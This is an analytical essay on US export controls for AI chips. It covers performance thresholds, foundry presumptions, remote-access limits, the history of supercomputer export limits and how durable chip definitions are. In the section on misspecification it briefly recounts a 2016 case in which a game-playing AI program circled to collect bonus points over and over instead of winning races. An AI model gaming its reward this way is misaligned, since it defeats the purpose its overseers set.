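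All these tests depend on knowing how fast the chip is. A chip factory (foundry) often doesn't know this, because its customers design the chips. In 2024, analysts found silicon made by TSMC in an AI processor from Huawei, a company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. Another Chinese chip designer had reportedly ordered the silicon.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foundry may struggle to catch such orders because a customer can misstate a chip's performance and the contract may prevent the foundry from analysing the design. Even with the design file, performance can be hard to work out. The customer can also send finished silicon to a separate packaging company, which may combine several pieces into a faster product.

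In 2023 the Bureau told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could meet the thresholds in 3A090, so in January 2025 it reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16-nanometre or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, the Bureau presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres unless shown otherwise. This presumption also covers modern phone processors.

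The January 2025 rule gave companies three ways to rebut the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density. The Bureau's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Intel and Qualcomm.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
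- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, with no separate figure for 2028. The Bureau thus allowed for growth in ordinary chips, but it has not made a similar allowance in the TPP thresholds.

Companies can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the chip's area by the number the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 140 million, a 200-square-millimetre chip counts as having 28 billion transistors, which is under the limit, while one of 250 counts as having 35 billion, which is over it. Real designs contain fewer transistors than the process allows, so in close cases a company can use design software for a better estimate.

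A foundry can check these facts much more easily than TPP, but they are only loosely related to AI. The Bureau considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same TPP per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, so a chip could be under the transistor limit and still belong in 3A090.a. Rebutting the presumption means the foundry no longer has to treat the chip as listed, but it doesn't change the chip's actual classification.

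In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to rebut the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for advanced chips. These places now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau regards as carrying a high risk of diversion. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and whether it applies can also depend on where a designer's parent company has its headquarters.

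*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, describes how the United States sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in other countries. According to the report, the change is also likely to affect Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms, which would lose a quick way to handle orders from foreign designers.

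For a designer in one of these places, a low transistor count may therefore no longer be enough, and the chip's status depends more on whether the Bureau trusts the company. This makes the presumption harder to evade, and the presumption would still cover a new kind of AI chip as long as a modern foundry made it. But makers of ordinary chips have to prove that their products are harmless.

### Counting a pool of chips

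Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy listed chips could often rent them. The Bureau had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy the chips and sell remote access to a customer in China.

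The new rule requires a licence if an exporter knows that listed chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another restricted country. The limit is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. That equals about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

The figure refers to the computing power that the data centre provides to such companies, so a site with 100,000 H100s could rent out 700 of them without a licence. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because linked data centres count together. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. A customer who rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies might still avoid the limit, depending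 on how the Bureau applies it. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be important topics in public comments.

For frontier training, 760 H100s is a small number. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need more than ten years to complete the example run of 10^26 operations. They still provide a useful amount of computing power. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800-hours, which would take 760 H800s about five months.

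The aggregate limit is the first part of these rules to measure roughly what matters for training, which is the total computing power available to one group of users. But it counts only chips already on the list and uses the same formula as before. The table shows how many chips of each type add up to a TPP of 12,000,000.

| Chip | Number of chips | Combined memory bandwidth, bytes per second | Do the chips count? |
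|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 760 | 2,500 trillion | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 1,800 | 3,200 trillion | Yes |
| Groq 3 | 1,250 | 190,000 trillion | Yes |
| RTX 5080 | 3,300 | 3,200 trillion | No |
| H20 | 5,100 | 20,000 trillion | No |

The rule treats a pool of Groq 3s at the limit as equal to a pool of H100s, although the Groq 3s could read their memory more than 70 times as fast and so could in principle produce far more text. A data centre could also fill a hall with RTX 5080s and rent them all to a Chinese company, and its count would still be zero, because the marketing test excludes those cards from the list.

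The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. Data centres don't need a licence to run them, because the Bureau judged that they don't pose the same threat to national security. Recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, so measuring the hardware can't distinguish the two uses. The Bureau has to rely on what data centres know and report about their customers' work.

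## How well can regulators forecast the hardware?

Every limit on chip speed depends on a forecast, because a limit that covers only data-centre chips today may cover laptops in a few years. The closest precedent is the US limit on supercomputer exports between 1991 and 2006. Officials defined supercomputers by theoretical speed while high-end computing was moving from specially designed processors to clusters of mass-market ones. They had to keep raising the limit and eventually replaced the formula. Some of the forecasts they and their advisers made are specific enough to check.

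### Supercomputer limits that kept rising

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, describes how the limits began. Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. It lifted controls on the first personal computers in 1985, because factories around the world were making millions of them and nobody could track them. In 1984, the United States and Japan agreed to control about ten of the fastest supercomputers, which they listed by name.

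In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), combined a computer's speeds on different kinds of numbers and adjusted them for bit length, much as TPP does for AI chips. The table shows the main changes, with figures from 1996 onward for countries such as China and Russia.

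| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. That is about 2.4-fold per year. The government revised the limit seven times in that period, or about once every 14 months. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete.

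Ordinary computers soon passed the early limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. That was at least four times as fast as the slowest machine that had counted as a supercomputer ten years earlier.

### From vector machines to clusters

Most supercomputers of the 1970s and 1980s were vector machines, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. The American company Cray made the best-known ones in small numbers and sold them directly to customers, so officials could easily locate them.

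Mass-market processors overtook them for economic reasons. Goodman and colleagues explain that a new processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only personal computers and workstations (powerful desktop machines) sold well enough to recover that cost. Supercomputer makers therefore began using workstation processors. Cray itself built its T3D from large numbers of Alpha chips, which another company had designed for workstations.

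Workstation makers also began putting many processors in one machine with shared memory. The performance of these machines grew about a hundredfold in the three years to 1995. A customer could buy a small version from a dealer and later add processors without telling the manufacturer.

India had an early success with mass-market parts. In 1986 its weather bureau installed a Cray, but export conditions kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers responded by building the Param 8600, introduced in 1992, from 64 processors that anyone could buy. Its peak speed was 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second, about nine times that of the original Cray-1.

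People next linked separate computers over a network to form clusters. By 1999 they had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The limit for a single machine was still 28,000 in August 2000. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective because buyers could link several smaller ones.

The State Department argued that clusters had made effective control impossible, while a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine. Both views had some support. Clusters worked well when each computer could handle its own part of a problem, but the networks of the mid-1990s were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside a supercomputer. Staff at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

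### Forecasts of uncontrollable computers

Goodman and colleagues proposed a method for setting the limit. Controls make sense only if some important military tasks require a very fast computer, hostile countries can do those tasks, and officials can control the computers. The limit should therefore be above the fastest computer that officials cannot control and below the slowest one that can do the military tasks.

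Goodman and colleagues judged whether officials could control a computer by considering its size, price and age, how many people owned one, whether dealers sold it and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They estimated that a successful model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. In mid-1995, this put the lower bound for a workable limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected the bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. The military tasks they examined needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, which left little room for a useful limit.

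The forecast was right about the direction of change and possibly about its speed. It implied growth of about a third each year, and the official limit for civilian buyers rose at almost the same rate between 1996 and August 2000. But official limits are an imperfect test of the forecast because lobbying by computer companies also influenced them. The forecast also largely left out clusters, because Goodman and colleagues considered their links too slow for a fair comparison. If clusters count, the true figure in 1999 was more than four times the 16,000 they had given as a minimum.

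The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) judged the forecast more favourably. In 1998 it announced that the study had correctly predicted that computers of over 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But the study had put the level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995, so the Bureau was checking a much easier prediction than the study had made.

The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), concluded that controls were still workable but much weaker. It found many military uses for fast computers, but few that were at once extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and impossible without a computer that officials could control.

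A government forecast from December 2001 proved wrong within months. The President's report to Congress justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. The report named ten manufacturers, but when GAO contacted them, it found that only Unisys was making such a server by May. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans, because there was little software or demand for such a powerful machine. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which wanted a higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not done its own formal study.

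### The formula of 2006

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on a few months earlier. For a computer with n processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and exports of computers above 0.75 WT to certain countries needed a licence.

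Suppose two computers each have a peak of one trillion 64-bit operations per second. The one with vector processors has an APP of 0.9 WT, which is above the limit, while the one with ordinary processors has an APP of 0.3 WT and would have to be two and a half times as fast to reach the limit.

With these weights, the Bureau put a judgement about specialisation into law. It explained that CTP treated computers with cheap, widely sold processors as equal to vector machines, even though vector machines mattered more for national security. Vector machines also used more of their peak speed on some important tasks, and the Bureau described the weight of 0.3 as a rough approximation of this difference. To apply the weights, it had to define a vector processor by its circuits. The processor needed instructions for whole lists of numbers, at least two units to carry them out, and at least eight registers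 (small stores inside the processor) of at least 64 numbers each.

A definition this precise soon becomes outdated. The vector registers in Intel's current server CPUs hold only eight 64-bit numbers each, so those processors get the lower weight even though they have vector instructions.

The Bureau had also considered counting processors, or including the bandwidth of memory or links, but found these measures hard to define or dependent on manufacturers' confidential data. CTP had partly accounted for links by reducing the count further when they were slow. In a computer without shared memory, the second to 32nd processors counted for at most 75% of their speed, and those after the 256th for at most 30%. The new formula dropped this calculation and excluded processors connected by an ordinary local network. The Bureau set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because China already had clusters of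 mass-market computers among the world's 500 fastest systems.

The requirement for 64-bit numbers has become the most outdated part of the formula. The Bureau wanted to stop counting arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had gained for sound and video. It saw no security benefit in including these operations and said counting them could make a computer look up to twice as capable as it was. AI now relies mostly on such arithmetic, but a chip that handles only numbers of 8 bits or fewer, such as IBM's NorthPole, has an APP of zero under the 2006 formula.

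### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

In *H200*, a commentary on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Lewis treats the MTOPS limits as a warning. He points out that buyers could get around them by combining slower chips, and that officials had to keep updating the limits as chips improved. Both problems have returned in some form. Lewis also expects controls on AI chips to strengthen China's own chip industry. However, his essay is mostly a list of controls that failed, so it can't show how often controls work.

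Assessments of the Cold War controls also differ. Goodman and colleagues considered the restrictions on supercomputers effective, with few known cases of a hostile country secretly obtaining one. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares Cold War export controls with current ones, concludes that the Soviet Union still got key technologies and that the list of controlled goods grew until enforcement weakened. Both accounts can be right, because supercomputers were much easier to track than most other controlled goods.

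The comparison with vector processors is weakest on spending. In 1994 the market for parallel computers was worth about $2.5 billion, while personal computers and ordinary workstations brought in about $105 billion. Mass-market processors therefore attracted most of the investment, and specialised ones fell behind. Today most of the investment goes to specialised chips. Judging by AMD's figures, Nvidia's data-centre division earned more in one quarter of 2026 than the world spent on server CPUs in all of 2025. As long as this continues, there is little reason to expect cheap general-purpose chips to overtake AI chips as they overtook vector processors.

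A few companies control the manufacture of AI chips and their memory, whereas dozens of firms sold personal computers. But nearly all the leading microprocessors of the 1990s also came from American companies or from firms that licensed American designs, and they were still hard to control because dealers sold them by the million. Having few suppliers helps officials only while those suppliers know who their customers are, which is much easier for AI chips than for gaming cards.

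The need for fast links between chips also helps today's regulators, though less than it might seem. Training a frontier model requires far more communication between chips than the tasks that suited early clusters, so slow networks are a bigger obstacle. But supercomputing moved to clusters despite this obstacle, as networks and software improved. Frontier AI already runs on huge clusters, so the remaining question is whether their builders could use ordinary chips. Goodman and colleagues noted that a network is only as controllable as its most controllable component. For an AI cluster, this could be the chips, their high-bandwidth memory or the equipment that links them.

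### Trends, physical limits and expert opinion

The simplest way to forecast chip performance is to extend a past trend. This works until the cause of the trend weakens, which can happen abruptly. When the Wassenaar members chose a limit for computer technology and software in 2005, they relied on chipmakers' projections for the end of 2007, including a dual-core Itanium running at 4 billion cycles per second. Intel's fastest Itanium on sale at the end of 2007 ran at 1.66 billion. Chipmakers had found that higher speeds produced too much heat and were adding more cores instead.

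Memory followed a similar pattern. According to the National Academies, the memory bandwidth of mass-market processors grew by 38% a year between 1982 and 2004, but by only 23% a year after 1995. This implies growth of about 49% a year before 1995. A forecaster who extended that rate to 2004 would have predicted almost six times the actual bandwidth.

Forecasters can use physical limits to estimate when a trend will end, as Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* does with data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explain nearly all the improvement in 32-bit arithmetic speed. The paper's model extends both trends until transistors shrink to around 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a few atoms, and designers can no longer fit more cores into the same number of transistors. The median forecast dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033. The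 model predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reached the bottom of that range in early 2025, with about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This is consistent with the model, which allows for up to ten times more. But the H100, an AI chip, reaches only about 0.67 × 10^14 FLOP/s on the same measure, because the model excludes the matrix circuits that give the H100 most of its advantage. The model also leaves out chips stacked in layers and new kinds of processor. It is therefore useful for forecasting consumer GPUs' performance on ordinary arithmetic, but not how far AI chips will stay ahead.

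The result still matters for the law because a GPU that does 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers has a TPP of 3,200 to 32,000 without using any matrix circuits. Most of this range is above the current threshold of 4,800, so ordinary graphics arithmetic alone could eventually bring a gaming card under the rule.

Forecasters can also ask how often similar events happened in the past, a method called reference-class forecasting. The supercomputer limits suggest that a fixed number lasts one to three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its first thresholds for AI chips after one year but appears to have kept the second set for three. But the purpose of the limits has changed. In the 1990s, the government mostly raised them to let ordinary products through. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes how the Biden administration lowered its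 threshold after 2022 to cover more chips and keep as large a lead as possible.

The choice of historical comparison can determine the forecast. Supercomputing moved from specialised processors to ordinary ones, while Bitcoin mining moved from CPUs to graphics cards and then to chips that can only mine. Like Bitcoin mining, frontier AI has a lot of money available for new chips. But its methods change a lot, as they do in supercomputing, so extreme specialisation is risky.

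Expert judgement can take such differences into account, but it is hard to score if the experts don't define their terms. Dongarra, Sterling and colleagues (2003) disputed a forecast by Bell and Gray about where supercomputing was heading, partly because Bell and Gray used "cluster" for almost any parallel computer built from repeated units. Similarly, GAO says in *Export Controls* that it could not assess the July 1999 limits because the government had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

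### How long a threshold lasts

If a class of chips has a TPP of P today and improves by a factor of g each year, it reaches a threshold T after

years = log(T ÷ P) ÷ log(g).

If the best chips in a consumer product have a TPP of 1,000 and improve 1.6-fold per year, they will cross the 4,800 threshold after about 3.3 years. The table shows how this time varies with the growth rate, and how much time a regulator would gain by doubling the threshold.

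| Growth per year | Years from 1,000 to 4,800 | Extra years from doubling the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.32-fold (doubling every 2.5 years) | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 2-fold | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2.4-fold (the rise in the limits of the 1990s) | 1.8 | 0.8 |

An error in the starting point matters less. At 1.6-fold growth, chips that start at 1,250 instead of 1,000 cross the threshold about six months earlier. The calculation gives the date when the first product crosses. Goodman and colleagues allowed about two years after that for many people to own one, so officials may have a little longer than the table suggests.

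Consumer chips rarely improve at a steady rate. By Nvidia's published specifications, the TPP of its best gaming card grew about 1.5-fold per year between 2020 and 2022, from about 2,300 (the RTX 3090) to 5,300 (the RTX 4090). At that rate, the next card, the RTX 5090, would have had a TPP of about 13,400 when it appeared in early 2025. Its actual TPP is 6,700, so growth had slowed to about 1.1-fold per year.

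Progress is uneven partly because consumers don't choose devices by their TPP. Phone and laptop makers add matrix circuits when there are programs that use them, and they have to keep down price, heat and battery use. This can hold growth below that of AI chips for years, but a popular new feature can also cause a sudden jump. In 2024, for example, Microsoft required laptops sold under its Copilot+ label to have an AI circuit that could perform 40 trillion operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, that is a TPP of 320. If laptops started at that minimum, they would take about 6 years to reach a TPP of 4,800 at 1.6-fold growth a year, and about 15 years at 1.2-fold.

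The date matters even if frontier developers never use such a laptop, because the rule would then cover millions of harmless products.

### Changes of method

Forecasters predict gradual improvement better than changes of method. Gradual improvement provides many measurements with largely the same cause, so forecasters can estimate a rate, compare it with new products each year and correct it. A new method has no measurements until someone tries it at a useful scale. In 2006, officials could estimate how fast 64-bit arithmetic would improve, but they had no trend from which to predict that arithmetic on shorter numbers would become strategically important.

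A method that runs on existing chips can also spread before officials notice it, but forecasting becomes easier again once a change has begun. Clusters were already common in 1995, and Goodman and colleagues recommended studying them separately because the technology was developing so quickly. An official who tracked the largest cluster each year could have seen that the limits for single machines were losing their purpose. AI regulators should therefore put less effort into guessing which new method will succeed and more into measuring how quickly the existing alternatives grow.

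### How rules change the chips

Regulation also affects the trend officials are trying to forecast. The clearest example is that Nvidia has made slower chips for China, such as the H20 and the RTX 5090 D. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* notes that Intel responded to the first thresholds in the same way.

Products sold under a limit are therefore poor evidence of what manufacturers can make. The top TPP among gaming cards sold in China fell from 5,300 with the RTX 4090 to 4,750 with the RTX 5090 D, although the technology had improved. Officials need to base their forecasts on products for unrestricted markets. They should also expect designers to improve whatever the formula leaves out, as Nvidia did with the H20's memory.

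A limit can also create new suppliers. India built its own parallel computers partly because foreign supercomputers were expensive and came with conditions. If controls lead a country to develop its own AI chips, a forecast that follows only American products will miss them. Goodman and colleagues allow for this by setting the lower bound at the performance of the fastest uncontrollable Western computer or the fastest one available in the countries of concern, whichever is higher.

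### Signs that would give early warning

Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year because they doubted that detailed projections would stay accurate for much longer than that. They thought officials could do the part of the review on uncontrollable computers quickly and cheaply, using product literature, the trade press and sales estimates. A similar review for AI chips could track the indicators below.

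| Indicator | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| TPP and memory bandwidth of the best phones, laptops, consoles and gaming cards | Ordinary products are approaching the legal limits |
| Orders for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging from makers of other products | Memory and packaging no longer distinguish AI chips |
| Fast direct links on gaming cards or ordinary servers | Large groups of these chips could train bigger models |
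| The largest model trained mainly on CPUs or gaming cards, compared with the frontier | Unlisted hardware is catching up |
| The share of frontier developers' computing that runs on unlisted chips | Frontier AI is moving outside the rules |
| New methods that need little matrix arithmetic and still match transformers as models grow | Existing ordinary chips could become competitive |
| The number of products just below a threshold | Manufacturers are designing around the rule |
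| Sales of used AI chips | Officials are losing track of chips that they once could locate |

Sales of used chips deserve attention now. One maker of high-end computers told Goodman and colleagues that half of its machines left their original sites within four years. The first H100s are about that old, and owners who replace them may sell them through dealers who keep worse records than Nvidia does. A resold H100 has the same legal status but is harder to find.

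Some indicators give more warning than others. Specifications and memory orders usually change before millions of products are in use. Reports from frontier developers that they run much of their work on unlisted chips come later, when the rules have already lost some coverage. New methods may give the least warning, and small experiments are a poor guide to them, so officials could ask developers to repeat a promising result with ten times as much computation before treating it as a sign of change.

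An indicator is most useful if officials decide in advance what level would make them act. In 1995, companies' estimates of how many installed computers would be too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. A regulator could choose a number in that range, or a larger one if better records made tracking easier, and use it to define "widely available". Companies and auditors could then check whether a product had reached that number, without relying on an industry forecast like the one about Itanium servers.

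## Which definitions would survive a change of hardware?

Better forecasts help officials set the number in a definition, but officials also have to choose what the number measures. No law can list every dangerous use of computing power, so lawmakers regulate something easier to check, such as a chip's arithmetic speed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, calls this substitute a proxy. A rule is misspecified if its proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, either because the drafters chose badly or because the technology changed.

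The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming this would teach it to win races. Instead, the program drove in tight circles and collected the same bonuses again and again.

A flawed proxy can still be worth having. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

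A definition can cover too little or too much. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full circle, so they were never legally "in orbit". It agreed to ban them only in 1979. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars used a definition that also covered many ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to replace the definition.

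*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that export rules on chips will, over time, cover chips that are already freely available abroad and miss others that can train powerful models because algorithms have improved.

### Seven things to measure

The simplest definition is a list of chip types, such as GPUs and TPUs. This works only if the next important chip belongs to a type already on the list. A server CPU with matrix units would be left out. The term "GPU" is also too broad, because it includes the graphics circuits in almost every laptop. Adding a broad type such as "chips designed for a single application" would include Bitcoin-mining chips.

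A definition based on arithmetic performance, which US law measures as TPP, can apply to any type of chip. It assumes that operations per second are a good guide to usefulness for AI and that ordinary products will stay below the limit. Nvidia's H20 weakened the first assumption, and its gaming cards weakened the second. The definition also has to specify which operations count. A recent Bitcoin-mining machine computes about 200 trillion hashes per second, and each hash takes several thousand simple integer operations. That is roughly 10^18 operations per second, about a thousand times as many as an H100 performs on 16-bit numbers. TPP excludes these operations because it counts only multiply-and-add operations.

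Memory bandwidth currently separates AI chips from other chips better than arithmetic speed does. The H100 reads its memory about twice as fast as the RTX 5090 gaming card and four times as fast as Intel's Xeon 6980P, a server CPU. But a bandwidth limit would stop working if frontier AI moved to chips that don't use separate memory chips, such as Nvidia's Groq 3. Counting memory on the processor would cover the Groq 3 but could also cover CPUs. The Xeon has 504 megabytes of shared on-chip memory, about as much as the Groq 3, and its 128 cores can together read their smallest, fastest memories at around 33 trillion bytes per second. Memory size is no better a test, because ordinary servers often have more memory than an H100, though it is much slower.

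A definition based on intended use assumes that buyers will use chips as the seller describes, so it leaves out a warehouse full of gaming cards running AI. Sellers also control the evidence of intended use, and their advertising is often ambiguous. Nvidia, for instance, advertises how fast its gaming cards do AI arithmetic.

A chip factory can check a definition based on transistor count and production process, but such a definition assumes that AI chips will remain unusually large and advanced. Ordinary chips have already caught up in transistor count. Apple's M3 Max, a 2023 laptop processor, has 92 billion, compared with the H100's 80 billion. New designs may also need less advanced factories. The American start-up Mythic made an analog AI chip with a 40-nanometre process, which is many generations old.

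Regulators can also count the total computing power in one place. They then don't need to decide whether a single gaming card is an AI chip, because only large groups of chips matter. This approach assumes that dangerous work will keep requiring a lot of computing power and that officials can find it. Regulators still have to add up the ratings of individual chips, so any flaw in TPP carries over to the total.

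Finally, a laboratory could run standard AI models on a chip and measure its performance. This would account for memory, links and arithmetic together, and it would work for analog chips with no clear bit length. The method depends on the test models resembling the ones people will use later. A manufacturer that wants a low score could also submit a chip with slow software and release faster software after the test.

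### Six hard cases

The Xeon 6980P's rating follows from Intel's figures for its 128 cores, each performing 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second:

TPP = 128 × 1,024 × 2 billion × 16 ÷ 1 trillion ≈ 4,200.

Intel also lists a speed of 3.2 billion cycles per second with all cores active. The Xeon may not sustain that speed when its matrix units are busy, but if it did, its TPP would be about 6,700. That would exceed the 4,800 limit in the US entry, which doesn't exclude CPUs.

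The other cases are the RTX 5090, Taalas's HC1 with a language model built into its circuits, the hypothetical analog chip with a TPP of either 4,000 or 8,000, a Bitcoin-mining chip, and a cluster of 10,000 RTX 5080 gaming cards. Each RTX 5080 has a TPP of only 3,600, but together the cards equal about 2,300 H100s. The limits in the table are examples, some taken from existing rules.

| Test | Xeon CPU | RTX 5090 | HC1 | Analog chip | Bitcoin chip | 10,000 RTX 5080s |
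|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a list of GPUs, TPUs and other AI accelerators | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| TPP of 4,800 or more per chip | Borderline | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Reads separate memory at 3 trillion bytes per second or more | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Designed or sold mainly for AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| At least 30 billion transistors and a 16-nanometre or newer process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design | No | Yes |
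| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | From 61 chips | From 38 chips | From 58 or 309 chips | From 32 or 64 chips | Never | Yes |
| At least half an H100's output on standard AI models | No | Depends on the model | Only on its own model | Depends on the model | No | Not individually |
| *Useful for training frontier models today?* | *Only in bulk* | *Only in bulk* | *No* | *No* | *No* | *Yes, with difficulty* |

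The memory test gives the same answer in all six cases, although it does cover the H100 and the H20. It therefore describes most current AI chips well, but could fail if the hardware changed.

The definition based on total computing power comes closest to the last row, because it covers the cluster but not individual CPUs or gaming cards. The list of types and the transistor test also cover the cluster, but only because they cover every card in it, including gaming cards.

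Even this test depends on how officials rate unusual chips. The HC1's TPP is about 820 or 4,400 depending on which bit length counts, so the limit is either 309 or 58 chips. The rating matters more for larger models. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so Taalas's simulated 34-chip system would perform around 890 trillion operations per second to produce 12,000 tokens per second. That is less than one H100's peak, even if the operations are counted as 16-bit arithmetic. A rule on running powerful models would need to account for such a system, but a rule on training could safely ignore it because nobody can retrain the built-in weights.

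### What each error costs

The best balance between the two errors depends on what happens once a rule covers a chip. If a domestic rule only requires reporting, a company covered unnecessarily just has to fill in a form, and officials can ask for information later if the rule misses an important data centre. Both errors do fairly little harm, so a broad definition makes sense. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, recommends using a training compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. With such a filter, a company whose model turns out to be harmless loses little.

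An export rule can block a sale, which makes it more damaging to cover harmless chips. The US government's notice of its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) estimates that completing a licence application takes 29.7 minutes. That excludes the wait for an answer, during which a customer who needs chips soon may buy from a foreign competitor. Failing to cover an important chip also does harm, because the seller can't take back chips already sold. But officials can stop further sales, as the United States did with the A800 and H800.

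The difference is greatest for a treaty meant to halt AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and that a secret project to build it "cannot be allowed to happen even once". On that view, missing one cluster could be worse than inspecting thousands of harmless ones. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely would accept more gaps in coverage in return for less intrusion.

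A treaty can still cover too much. If inspectors have to visit every company's server room, they have less time for suspicious sites, and governments may refuse to sign.

### Registering more than 16 H100s

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. To enforce these limits, it would require governments to register every "covered chip cluster" and place it in a facility open to inspectors. A cluster is covered if its computing power exceeds 16 H100-equivalents (a combined TPP of 253,184) or if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines linked at more than 25 billion bits per second, or work together on a task over any network.

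The limit of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. Using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals owned that many. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, and say the limit might have to fall to eight.

They chose to count computing power because they see no clear line between AI chips and other chips. However, their text still defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI. It adds that other hardware "can be effectively repurposed" and leaves the precise definition to an annex. AI chips must also be made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, which would exclude an analog chip like Mythic's.

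The annex would have to settle whether CPUs count. If they do, 61 Xeons would form a covered cluster, and many ordinary companies have that many server processors. A single server with two Xeons could even exceed the memory limit, because it can hold more than 1,280 gigabytes. If CPUs don't count, a government could build a large cluster of them without registering it. An exemption for CPUs not running AI would avoid both outcomes, but inspectors would need to know what the CPUs were doing.

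Gaming cards can exceed the threshold for much less than $500,000. It takes 38 RTX 5090s, which together cost about $76,000 at launch. A small animation studio might own that many, but hardly any household would.

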